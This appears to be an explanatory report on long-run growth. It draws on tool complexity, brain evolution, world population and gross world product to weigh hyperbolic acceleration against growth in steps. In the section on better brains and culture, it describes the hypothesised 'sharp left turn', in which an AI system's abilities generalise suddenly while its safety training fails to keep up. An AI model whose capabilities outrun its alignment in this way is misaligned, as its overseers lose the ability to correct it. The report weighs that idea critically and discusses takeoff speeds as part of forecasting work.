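Paige and Perreault's article covers 62 tool-making sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert. Until 1.8 million years ago, the sequences had two to four units. From then until about 600,000 years ago they had four to seven, a range that ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) describes as overlapping the baseline or slightly above it. After that they had five to 18. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago.

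That date depends on how far above the baseline a tool has to be. The dissertation, using an earlier set of 56 sequences, included a seven-unit sequence from about 1.8 million years ago. Because seven units is above the baseline of six, the dissertation concluded that hominins were already relying on some cumulative culture by about two million years ago. The article used a stricter test, that tools be significantly more complex than the baseline, and arrived at a date more than a million years later.

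The baseline could also be wrong in either direction. Early hominins may have been better inventors than chimpanzees, in which case they could have made even some seven-unit tools without help from earlier generations. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* finds little reason to infer from the earliest tools that their makers copied know-how. Or cumulative culture may have begun earlier, in materials that rot. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi, who was not involved in the study, suggested wooden structures, ropes and nets as examples in Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*.

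Simple tools are weak evidence that culture was missing. Some toolmaking sequences from the last 12,000 years have only six steps, although the people who used them had fully modern culture. They may have had no use for anything more elaborate. An improvement can also make a sequence simpler by removing a step.

### Did the pace change 600,000 years ago?

Even if the tools became more complex, they need not have crossed a threshold, because a smooth acceleration would also leave most of the change near the end. The two are harder to tell apart because fewer early sites survive. Of the 56 sequences in the dissertation, 12 are older than about 770,000 years and 44 are younger, so the later period has about 12 times as many per million years.

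Larger samples tend to include more extreme values. If tools had never changed, the longest of the 56 sequences would still fall among the 44 recent ones about 79% of the time. The median length is less sensitive to sample size, and it also rose, from five units before about 800,000 years ago to ten between 770,000 and 12,000 years ago. So the rise is probably real, but its date is far less certain.

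Paige tested the date with a statistical model in which new techniques appeared at random, at an average rate that changed once. Paige also applied the model to a second measure, the number of kinds of tool and stone core in each of 1,195 collections. Further runs allowed for errors in dates and counts, and then also for the surplus of recent sites. The table gives the range that, under the model, has a 90% probability of containing the date of the change, in millions of years ago.

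| Data | Steps in a sequence | Kinds of tool and core |
|---|---|---|
| Original counts | 0.04–0.74 | 0–3.51 |
| Allowing for errors | 0.04–2.71, with gaps | 0–3.49 |
| Also allowing for extra recent sites | 0–3.39 | 0–3.49 |

After both corrections, dates in the last million years remained the most probable, but the model could rule out almost no date in the record. The second measure never gave a clear date, despite its much larger sample. The model also assumed exactly one change of pace, so it could estimate when a threshold occurred, if there was one, but couldn't test whether a threshold fits better than gradual acceleration. The later article has only slightly more sequences, 62, so the same difficulty applies.

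Other finds support a change at roughly this time. ASU News mentions regular use of fire, hearths and wooden structures shaped with hafted tools (stone blades fixed to handles). *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest evidence of cumulative culture between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, because the tools of that period are very hard to learn by watching alone. These finds are partly independent of the step counts, but more recent wood and hearths are more likely to survive.

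Toolmaking had also advanced earlier. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* compared how deeply toolmakers nested one set of actions inside another. The nesting was deeper for Acheulean tools, the handaxe tradition that began about 1.8 million years ago, than for the older Oldowan tools, and it was shallower in chimpanzee tool use than in human toolmaking. Because there was at least one intermediate stage, this history is harder to describe as a single abrupt change.

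Here too, the apparent growth rate depends on what is counted. A count that stops at 33 techniques can't grow exponentially for long. But the number of ways to combine techniques grows much faster than the number of techniques, since ten techniques form 45 pairs and 20 form 190. The range of combinations toolmakers could try can therefore grow rapidly even when the number of techniques rises slowly.

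People can combine ideas from different traditions, which is one reason to expect growth to accelerate once know-how can accumulate. Paige cites models in which such combinations make culture grow faster than exponentially. Before know-how could accumulate, a group might have forgotten techniques as fast as it invented them, because learners copied badly or the only expert died young. Better copying could then have pushed the feedback loop past its critical strength.

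Preserving a technology was evidently not enough for it to advance. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap between dated Oldowan sites in Africa long enough to suggest that hominins had lost the knowledge of toolmaking. Yet they made simple tools for over a million years without adding much to them, whether they taught one another or kept reinventing the same methods.

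### Yudkowsky's argument from brain evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked how much extra intelligence a given amount of work on improving a mind would produce, and whether the gains would shrink as the mind got better. He looked for evidence in natural selection because it is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence.

His argument starts with the fact that an adult's brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. A mutation that enlarges the brain will tend to spread only if its benefits to survival and reproduction outweigh its drawbacks. Hominin brains kept growing for millions of years, so the benefits of extra brain tissue must still have outweighed the drawbacks at 400 ml, 800 ml and 1,200 ml. If each addition had helped far less than the last, growth should have stopped early.

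Yudkowsky thought the brain's organisation may have mattered as well as its size. Changes in organisation could have made extra tissue more useful, just as better software can make a faster computer worth buying. The growing skulls would then be a visible sign that improvements to cognition in general were still worth having.

Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first brains to those of apes, but only about seven million to get from there to humans. It worked by the same blind process throughout and did not become more effective as brains improved, so if further improvements had become sharply harder to find, the last stretch should have been the slowest.

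Unlike hominins, who could not use their better brains to redesign their brains, an AI system could apply its abilities to AI research. If evolution made steady progress with constant power, a process that gains power from its own results should progress faster.

Yudkowsky pictures natural selection as putting effort into improving minds at a constant rate. If a mind's ability is proportional to the total effort spent so far, ability grows at a steady rate. If ability is the base-10 logarithm of total effort, each additional unit of ability requires ten times as much total effort, and progress soon becomes very slow. The hominin record makes the logarithmic case look unlikely.

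If the mind does the work of improving itself, effort x accumulates at a rate equal to ability c, or dx/dt = c. Growth is then exponential if c = x. It becomes hyperbolic only if returns increase, as when c = x^1.5, which gives the growth equation with B = 0.5. If c is the logarithm of x, percentage growth eventually falls. In this simple loop, steady returns to brain evolution would therefore point to exponential growth, not to a rising percentage growth rate. But it is hard to establish that returns are steady without an agreed unit of intelligence.

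Another problem with the argument is that a trait could benefit a hominin without making it much more capable. Trees in a forest grow tall because their neighbours do, although the extra height doesn't bring the forest any more sunlight. Similarly, if hominins competed to outwit one another, a slightly larger brain could have remained valuable even if each extra millilitre added less and less ability. Brains may also have become easier to supply with energy. According to ASU News, early hominins probably used tools to reach meat, marrow and organs, and this richer food would have made it easier to sustain a large brain.

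Constant effort is also doubtful. Püschel and colleagues take the different growth rates within species as a sign that selection for larger brains varied in strength, and reject a single, constant pressure over the whole period. They suggest that brain size may have formed a feedback loop with social life, culture, technology or language. In that case, brains may have grown faster in later species because selection was stronger, and the speed would be weak evidence of how difficult the improvements were. Yudkowsky recognised that selection on cognition might have intensified, and he also considered the selection effect behind Carter's hard steps.

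The fossils make it unlikely that ape brains were already close to a ceiling, or that every further gain was many times harder to achieve than the last. This is evidence against the most pessimistic views of returns to intelligence, but it is too weak to show how fast an AI system would improve itself.

### Better brains or shared knowledge

Hanson, who debated the question with Yudkowsky in 2008, attributes most of human success to culture. He argues that humans advanced beyond other primates because they could copy one another well enough for innovations to spread and build up. One person with a human brain, raised without those accumulated innovations, would not have invented farming or metalworking.

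The two records fit this account fairly well. Brains had roughly doubled from *Australopithecus* size before the longest tool-making sequences appeared, and they have shrunk during the period when technology advanced most. Neanderthals and modern humans evolved separately for hundreds of thousands of years, yet their tools before 12,000 years ago were about equally complex. In Paige's small sample, the median number of tool-making steps was 10.5 for Neanderthals and their close relatives and 10 for modern humans. A shared, inherited ability for culture would explain this similarity more easily than a late major change in the *Homo sapiens* brain.

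Culture still needs a suitable brain, since chimpanzees raised by people do not grow up to speak or do arithmetic as children do. A modest change in the brain could have had enormous effects if it made copying reliable enough for know-how to accumulate. Hanson's explanation allows for this, but it suggests that much of the gain came from first getting access to other people's discoveries, a step that can happen only once.

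In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano considers why humans are so much better than chimpanzees at technology when their brains are only about three times as large. He argues that evolution selected chimpanzees for living as chimpanzees, not for technological ability, and that a few simple changes might have made them much better at technology without benefiting them much at the time. The gap would suggest that a small improvement can suddenly bring vast abilities if evolution had been selecting for technological ability all along.

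Selection also favors an ability only if it helps individuals leave more descendants now, regardless of whether it will let the species dominate the planet in 100,000 years. Someone who teaches a useful skill to the whole group may gain little from it personally. The trait under selection can change gradually while a by-product that is not under selection, such as skill at building machines, increases rapidly.

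Gradual brain growth followed by a late rise in tool complexity is roughly what Christiano's explanation predicts, but it supports the explanation only modestly because the date of the tool transition is uncertain. He expects smoother progress in AI because developers try to make their systems useful at every stage and should find easy improvements quickly. This reasoning applies only to abilities that developers measure and work on. An ability nobody has tried to improve could still rise suddenly, as technology did in Christiano's account of human evolution.

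Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, raised a different objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its safety training fails to keep up. Supporters of the idea had cited humans as a precedent. Pope replied that the human jump came from an unusual gap between two kinds of learning.

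Animals learn within a lifetime, much faster than genes change over generations. They had been learning this way for hundreds of millions of years, but nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Cultural transmission let hominins pass on part of what they learned, so knowledge could accumulate across generations. Their abilities could then increase sharply without a comparable change in brain design.

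AI training has no obvious equivalent of this long-wasted supply of learning. Developers adjust the connections inside a network directly, so the network retains what it learns, and they can copy it exactly. Language models also start with a huge amount of human culture, because they train on human writing. Pope's argument therefore makes it hard to use the human jump as a precedent for a similar jump in AI. The argument applies less fully to what a model works out while people are using it. If developers discard those results after each session, a better way to keep and share them could let models use some learning that would otherwise be lost, though the backlog would probably be much shorter than the one hominins had.

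Pope left open the possibility of rapid AI progress, since AI systems might speed up AI research and help create more capable successors. Hominins took a different route, gaining better tools through cultural learning long before they had any means of designing a better brain.

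## World population since 10,000 BCE

Around 10,000 BCE, as the last ice age ended, perhaps four million people were alive. The population has since doubled about eleven times, to more than eight billion. Brain size doubled only twice, so population data offer a much better chance of identifying the growth curve.

### The doomsday equation

In November 1960, three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois published a formula for world population in *Science*. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, had collected 24 estimates covering the years from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy one another. The curve that fitted them best was:

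N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. N goes to infinity as t approaches 2026.87, which is mid-November 2026. The growth is hyperbolic, with an exponent B of about 1.01, so each doubling takes roughly half of the time left before that date. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The calculated margin of error for the date was 5.5 years, assuming that population stayed on the curve. The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains that the exact day, Friday the 13th, was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

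Crowding usually slows the growth of animal populations, but von Foerster and colleagues argued that communication can reverse this. In their account, people who can communicate form coalitions, until eventually the whole population acts as a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition plays better, so their model lets the growth rate rise with population size, N. They did not explain how the coalition keeps more people alive.

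They also claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Such a stable end date would favour a true hyperbola, but this was not a real test of forecasting, because the world population figures for Charlemagne's time are modern reconstructions that were not available to him.

For the first three decades after 1960, the formula's figures were slightly too low. It gives 2.8 billion people for 1960 and 5.0 billion for 1990, when the actual numbers were about 3.0 and 5.3 billion. Its figures passed the actual population during the 1990s, and for July 2026 it gives about 500 billion. The United Nations estimate that month was 8.3 billion, according to *Weltbevölkerungstag*, a German news report in the Rhein-Zeitung.

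The formula also fails in the distant past. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated, for fun, that it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. A hyperbola grows extremely slowly when far from its end date, so the population must have grown in some other way at first.

### How more people could produce faster growth

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Kremer (1993) replaced the coalition with a testable mechanism. His model has three steps.

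First, technology determines how much food and other goods people can produce from a fixed amount of land. Each additional worker adds less than the one before, because everyone has less land to work with. If land's share of output is one third, which Kremer considers generous, income per person is A/p^(1/3), where A is the level of technology and p is the population.

Second, as Thomas Malthus assumed, population rises when income is above the level at which births and deaths balance, and falls when it is below. Suppose a new plough raises A by 10%. Incomes rise by 10% at first, but the population then grows, leaving less land per person, until income returns to its original level. By then the population is 33% larger, since 1.1 cubed is 1.33.

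Third, everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. An invention takes the same resources to make however many people use it, and one person's use doesn't stop anyone else's. Technology therefore improves by an annual percentage proportional to the population, g·p, where p is the population and g measures how inventive each person is.

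Population grows three times as fast as technology in percentage terms because of the cube in the second step. Its growth rate is therefore 3g·p, which doubles when the population doubles. This is the growth equation with B equal to 1.

Separate evidence supports the second step. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries before industrialisation and found that better technology had led to larger populations but not to significantly richer ones.

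The third step seems to conflict with the history of China and India, which had enormous populations but long remained poor. Kremer replies that inventions spread between countries, even if slowly, so what matters is the population of the whole connected world. Belgium, for example, is rich because it can use technology invented anywhere. He also allows that poor people may have less chance to invent. In his model that doesn't prevent acceleration, because income stays about the same for most of history while the number of inventors rises.

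Inventions might also become harder to find. Suppose each one adds a fixed amount to A instead of a fixed percentage, so its proportional effect shrinks as technology advances. The growth rate of population then rises with p^(2/3) instead of p. Growth is still hyperbolic, but with a smaller B. The loop can therefore continue despite a considerable decline in the returns to research, provided that the number of researchers keeps rising.

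Another possibility is that technology drove its own growth, independently of population. To match the long-run record, technology's growth rate would have to rise eightfold each time technology doubled. Kremer rules this out because technology about doubled in the decades after the Second World War without such a rise in its growth rate.

### Testing the model against the record

Kremer tested the model on 37 periods between one million BCE and 1990. Most of the figures before 1900 came from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). His simplest fit gives a growth rate of about 0.52% a year for every billion people alive. The table compares the growth rates this rule predicts with growth over the period after each date.

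| Year | Population (millions) | Growth that followed (% a year) | Growth by the rule (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The rule fits population growth well from about 1000 to 1960 CE, except during disasters such as the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, when population stagnated or fell. It fits earlier growth poorly. In the millennium after 5000 BCE, population grew more than ten times as fast as the rule implies. Growth was also faster around 1000 BCE than around the year 1, although there were far fewer people.

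Kremer points out that population growth sped up long before industrialization. It averaged 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, and 0.073% from then until 1600. But by his figures, the average population was more than ten times larger in the second period than in the first. A model in which the growth rate is proportional to population therefore predicts that the rate should have risen more than tenfold, but it only doubled.

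This helps explain why estimates of B differ so much. Kremer's ranged from about 0.9 to 1.4, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he included the years after 1960. Garfinkel, using data only up to 1700, got −0.2 to 0.5. Kremer's figures are higher largely because they include the last three centuries, when growth rates were highest and changed most. Roodman also objects that the statistics don't properly account for how a shock such as a plague affects later growth.

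### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer used a natural experiment to test his theory without relying on the shape of any growth curve. Around the end of the ice age, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which then had almost no contact until about 1500. If these regions began with similar technology and population densities, the largest had the most inventors and should have advanced furthest.

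By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars. Australia's hunter-gatherers had boomerangs, spear-throwers and polished stone tools. Tasmanians had none of these and had even lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which covers only 680 square kilometres, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

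If size made no difference, the chance of the four surviving regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. After choosing g to match the Old World, Kremer also used the model to predict each region's population density.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by design) |
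| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The predictions for Australia and Tasmania are close, partly because the model predicts almost no growth for such small populations. The prediction for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. To match the Old World, Kremer also needed growth of 3.35% a year per billion people, over six times the rate he had estimated from world population. He suggests that differences in land quality, or an underestimate for 10,000 BCE, may explain part of this.

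The experiment covers only four or five regions, and they differed in more than size. A larger landmass is likely to have more kinds of plants and animals worth domesticating, which could produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors didn't matter. Still, Tasmania's losses are hard to explain without some effect of population, since a small group can lose a skill when a few experts die. The experiment supports the idea that larger connected populations build up technology faster, but it provides little evidence about whether the resulting growth was hyperbolic.

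### A break around 1693?

Yakovenko went back to the doomsday curve with newer data, running from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He gives population growth two parts:

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

The first part of the equation is ordinary exponential growth, which occurs however small the population is. The second part comes from people's effect on one another and becomes dominant as the population rises. A population that follows this equation grows almost exponentially while it is small and hyperbolically once it is large, and no special event is needed to cause the change.

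Yakovenko finds that population grew almost exponentially until about 3000 BCE. The body of the paper gives a time constant T of 2,800 years, so population doubled about every 1,900 years. The abstract gives 2,080 years, but the paper's other figures are consistent only with 2,800. Growth then accelerated mildly until about 1700. If that trend had continued, there would be about 0.8 billion people today, and population would become infinite in 3130.

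After 1700, the same equation fits the data only with new constants. C falls from 10.9 × 10^11 to 2.63 × 10^11, and the singularity moves earlier, to 2030. The two fitted curves cross in 1693, when there were about 0.58 billion people. At that population, N²/C is about 0.3 million extra people a year with the old constant and 1.3 million with the new one. Adding the equation's other term, N/T, brings the totals to about 0.5 and 2.3 million, so the growth rate jumps from 0.09% to 0.39% a year.

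So Yakovenko's population history contains both acceleration and a threshold. The growth rate steps up in 1693 and then keeps rising, faster than before, whereas in one of Hanson's growth modes it would settle at a new level.

The older figures that Kremer used show a gentler change. Growth averaged about 0.18% a year between 1500 and 1700 and 0.39% in the eighteenth century, so the rate doubled instead of quadrupling. It had already reached 0.25% in the sixteenth century, before wars and the fall of China's Ming dynasty stopped growth. The 1693 date is also less precise than it looks, because it marks where two smooth curves meet, and Yakovenko fitted each of them to centuries of data.

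Yakovenko attributes the break to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. As evidence, he shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. This correlation doesn't establish that fossil fuels caused the population growth, because more people burn more coal even if something else, such as potatoes and maize from the Americas, allowed the population to grow. Half of the increase in carbon dioxide since 1700 came after 1987, when population growth was no longer accelerating.

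### How far to trust the early figures

All of these results depend on population estimates for times when almost nobody was counting. Guinnane (2023), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, criticizes the most widely used source, the McEvedy and Jones atlas. Guinnane argues that for most countries, the atlas's figures before 1500 are little more than guesses, as are many of the later ones. The atlas also doesn't include research since 1978, though economists still use it heavily. According to the Long Now Foundation, those who have relied on it include Oded Galor, who co-wrote the study of pre-industrial incomes above.

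His most damaging point for Kremer is that McEvedy and Jones, in compiling the atlas, often inferred a country's population from their impression of its economy. If they assumed that more advanced societies had more people, then finding that technology and population rose together proves very little.

Kremer had anticipated some of this in 1993. He noted that random errors would tend to hide the pattern he was looking for, because an estimate that is too low makes growth in the next period look too fast, and small populations then seem to grow quickly. The atlas also seemed to describe history as a series of revolutions followed by plateaus, so its bias should have worked against a smooth acceleration. Three other sets of estimates gave him similar results. These arguments deal with random errors better than with shared assumptions, and scholars who compile world totals often draw on the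 same few sources.

Some conclusions hold even if the data are poor. Suppose the population figures for 10,000 BCE and the year 1 could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the figure for 1700 by 25%. Average annual growth would then be between about 0.02% and 0.05% from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, between 0.02% and 0.13% from the year 1 to 1700, and between 0.5% and 0.7% from 1700 to 1960.

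Growth was therefore much faster after 1700 than before, whatever the errors. It was also far faster after farming began than during the ice age, when Kremer puts it below 0.001% a year. But the ranges for the two middle periods overlap, so it is uncertain whether growth sped up at all between the first farmers and 1700. A smooth hyperbola and a sequence of steps disagree most about exactly those centuries. (Estimates of world output for the same period inherit the problem, because they rely on the same population figures.)

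Population growth did accelerate after 1700, when the record is much better. The growth rate kept climbing, from about 0.3% a year to 2% in the 1960s, though Kremer's loop may not account for all of the increase.

### Why the acceleration ended

Part of the rise came from the demographic transition, the shift from many births and early deaths to few of both. Death rates usually fall first, and population grows quickly until birth rates follow. Countries went through this at different times, and as more of them entered the fast-growing stage, world population growth sped up. The boost is temporary because each country can make the transition only once.

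Birth rates then fell almost everywhere. The world average was 4.97 children per woman in the early 1950s, according to UN figures that Roodman cites, and is about 2.2 now, according to Rhein-Zeitung. World population growth peaked at around 2% a year in the 1960s.

Growth would have had to stop accelerating soon in any case. With ten years left on the doomsday curve, population would double in about five years. Women of childbearing age make up roughly a quarter of the population, so each would need to have a baby about every 21 months, even if nobody died. Children also take 15 to 20 years to grow up and have children of their own, a delay that may not apply to AI systems that build their successors. But 2% a year is well below what is biologically possible, since some countries have grown at more than 3%. The acceleration actually ended because people chose to have smaller families.

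Kremer's simple model assumed that population catches up with technology at once. In his fuller model, births can no longer keep pace as technology improves faster, so income per person starts to rise. Higher incomes at first lead to more surviving children, but beyond a certain income they lead to fewer. Economists have offered several explanations for this reversal. When wages are high, parents give up more income to spend time raising children, especially as women's earnings rise. Parents also spend more on educating each child. Population growth then falls because the feedback between population and technology has raised incomes, not because food has run out.

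Yakovenko has a different explanation. He looks at the time in which population would grow by a factor of about 2.7 at its current rate. On the hyperbola this time shrinks to zero, but Yakovenko argues that it cannot fall far below a human lifetime, and his fit gives a minimum of 64 years. His argument is more a description of the limit than an explanation, because he doesn't say how lifespan would make couples have fewer children.

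To fit the slowdown since 2000, Yakovenko rounds off the hyperbola so that it peaks instead of going to infinity. He forecasts a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, while the UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The UN's current estimate of 8.3 billion is already above Yakovenko's maximum, though he used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower.

A peak in 2030 looks unlikely. The large generations born when families were bigger are now of childbearing age, and people are living longer, so population keeps growing for decades after fertility falls. Yakovenko's formula leaves out people's ages. It also makes the decline a mirror image of the rise, so population would fall to 5.82 billion by 2062, an average net loss of about 75 million people a year after the peak.

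The UN may nevertheless be expecting the peak too late. APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, a Russian news report, describes a 2026 study by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick. They estimate that world fertility has probably dropped below the level needed to keep population constant. Fertility was falling in 219 of the 236 countries they examined, and none showed signs of levelling off. If the decline continues, they expect population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056.

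Whichever date proves right, extra output no longer leads to more people, although more people can still produce more ideas and ideas still raise output. Since the 1960s, population has therefore been a poor guide to whether the economy as a whole is still accelerating.

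## World economic output: one accelerating curve or a series of steps

Economic output kept rising quickly after population growth slowed, because people became richer. Gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, is therefore a fuller measure of growth than population. In Roodman's series, GWP rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019 (in 1990 dollars), which is about fifteen and a half doublings, compared with eleven for population.

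Hanson modeled the history of world output as a series of growth modes. Roodman fitted much the same history with a single random process in which the growth rate tends to rise with output. Garfinkel doubts that the figures for years before 1500 are good enough to show continuous acceleration.

### Four million people times $400

Nobody measured output in 10,000 BCE, so the first figure is an estimate. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) gives the calculation as four million people times $400 each. The $400 is the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimate of a subsistence income, and the population figure comes from the McEvedy and Jones atlas that Guinnane criticised.

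Maddison also estimated average world income for the year 1 ($467), the year 1000 ($453) and various dates from 1500 onwards. Roodman filled the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, his series shows world income falling from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think that average income in Europe rose after the Black Death.

Because income per person barely changes in the early estimates, the output figures up to 1700 mostly repeat the population figures. Measured in doublings, population growth accounts for 91% of output growth between 10,000 BCE and 1700, and just under half of it since then.

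The economist Brad De Long, whose 1998 series Hanson used, estimated early incomes differently. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, average income was about $1,165 higher for each extra percentage point of population growth. De Long applied this relationship to population growth back to one million BCE. Roodman objects that it comes from a period when the world was escaping Malthusian conditions, so it may not hold for the millennia when those conditions prevailed. Between the years 1 and 1000, income rises from $404 to $494 in De Long's estimates but falls slightly in Maddison's.

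De Long also added an extra fourfold increase in output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for new and better goods. This raises growth in those two centuries by about 0.7 percentage points a year and leaves earlier growth unchanged, although goods also improved between 800 and 1800. Part of the modern acceleration in De Long's series therefore comes from this adjustment.

### Hanson's three modes

Hanson fitted a model to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. The model has three parts, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. Each part grows at its own constant rate, and the faster ones start out too small to notice. The table shows the results from the May 2000 version of his paper. For comparison, Hanson included the growth of animal brain size, which had to come before any human economy.

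| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest part | Growth during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | about 16 doublings (of brain size) |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 doublings, or 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 doublings, or 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | over 9.2 doublings, or 590-fold |

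The world economy has never kept up a doubling time of 6.3 years. That is the speed it would eventually reach if industry took over completely, and the estimate depends on how the model combines old and new parts. If x is the size of the old part and y the size of the new one, total output is:

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The number a controls how abrupt the change is. If a is 1, the formula is ordinary addition. If a is very large, output equals the larger of the two parts, so growth switches suddenly from one rate to the other. If a is close to zero, growth shifts from one rate to the other over a long time. Economists call this formula a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function.

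The growth rate of the total is the average of the two parts' rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. Suppose the new part is a thousandth the size of the old one. When a is 1, the new part gets about 0.1% of the weight. When a is 0.094, Hanson's estimate for industry, it gets 34%. His estimate for farming was 2.4, which means a sharp switch. He thinks the two transitions differed because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial techniques spread to farms.

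Because a is so low, the industrial "step" takes centuries. The model's doubling time falls from about 150 years in 1700 to 60 in 1800, 27 in 1900 and 14 in 2000, and it is still falling. Hanson builds his model from exponentials, but it produces smooth acceleration over the last three centuries. He disagrees with the hyperbolic reading mainly about earlier growth.

The three-mode model had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting simple hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in 2004. The three-mode model fits better partly because it has eight adjustable parameters, while the hyperbola has three.

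The hunting mode has the weakest support. Its growth rate depends on a couple of prehistoric population figures, one of which is half a million people at some time between one million and 500,000 BCE. When Roodman multiplied the population density and land area given in the original source, he got 9.65 million, more than twice the estimate for 10,000 BCE. With that figure, there would have been no growth over the rest of the period. The starting figure, about 10,000 people two million years ago, comes from genetic evidence, which Roodman points out covers only the ancestors of people alive today, not everyone alive at the time.

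### A doubling time of days

Hanson assumed that the next mode would speed growth up by about as much as earlier modes had. The doubling time fell by a factor of about 152 from brain growth to hunting, 246 from hunting to farming and 144 from farming to industry. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives doubling times of about 15, 9 and 16 days for the next mode.

The close agreement is misleading because there are only three ratios, one of which compares an economy with animal brains, and two of which involve the hunting mode. The answer also changes with how the modes are combined. When Hanson simply added them, he needed four exponentials to fit the data, the latest with a doubling time of 15 years. The next doubling time could then be anything from 18 days to four years. An earlier announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), gave a range of one month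 to four years.

To date the next mode, Hanson assumed that industry would last for as many doublings of output as farming or hunting had. His preferred CES version put the new mode's arrival in 1976 or 1996, before he wrote the paper. Simple addition gave 1963, 2032 or 2066, depending on which earlier mode he used as the guide. In the final version of the paper, dated December 2000, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days.

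### Roodman's random process

Roodman wrote his technical paper in 2020 and posted it as a preprint in May 2026. It adds chance to the growth equation from the beginning of the report. Over a very short time dt, output Y changes by:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

The term with s is the familiar feedback, and the term with δ is a constant percentage gain or loss. The last term represents random shocks, where dW is a tiny random step up or down and σ sets how strongly such steps affect output.

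Shocks have lasting effects in this model. A plague that reduces output also reduces the growth rate afterwards, and a lucky invention raises both, so histories with the same starting point can end up far apart. Of the 20 simulated histories Roodman shows, all starting from the output of 10,000 BCE, one explodes by 3000 BCE and some have still not exploded by 5000 CE.

Roodman's preferred fit uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with roughly one figure per decade after 1950, and gives B = 0.55 (standard error 0.05). Each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46% (a factor of 2^0.55), so the next doubling takes about 68% as long. In the median simulation starting from 2019, output reaches infinity in 2047, with a standard error of eight years. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* expresses this as a 50% chance that annual growth reaches at least 30% by 2043.

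Within the model, the probability that output never explodes is about 10^−69, but the chance that the model is wrong is far larger.

The explosion date also depends on the choice of data. When Roodman used every annual figure after 1950, B fell to 0.43 and the median year moved to 2073. Keeping the decade spacing but adding three estimates from before 10,000 BCE gave a B of 0.63 and a median year of 2041. Possible errors in the early figures mattered less. Roodman divided the earliest output figure by 2.7, with smaller corrections for later ones, and the date moved only to 2050. Multiplying instead of dividing gave 2043.

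Ending the data earlier is a more revealing check. With figures only up to 2000, the median explosion year was 2031, and adding nineteen more years of data moved it 16 years later. With De Long's figures up to 2000, the median was 2022, which has already passed.

### Why output would not become infinite

Roodman does not expect infinite output, and argues that the equation must fail first. In the equation, progress is a continuous stream of tiny improvements that take effect everywhere at once. This may be accurate enough when the economy grows by 1% a year, but not when it grows by 1% an hour, because real inventions take time to spread. People in the model also reinvest their output by a fixed rule, however strange the economy becomes, whereas real people would react to such changes or anticipate them.

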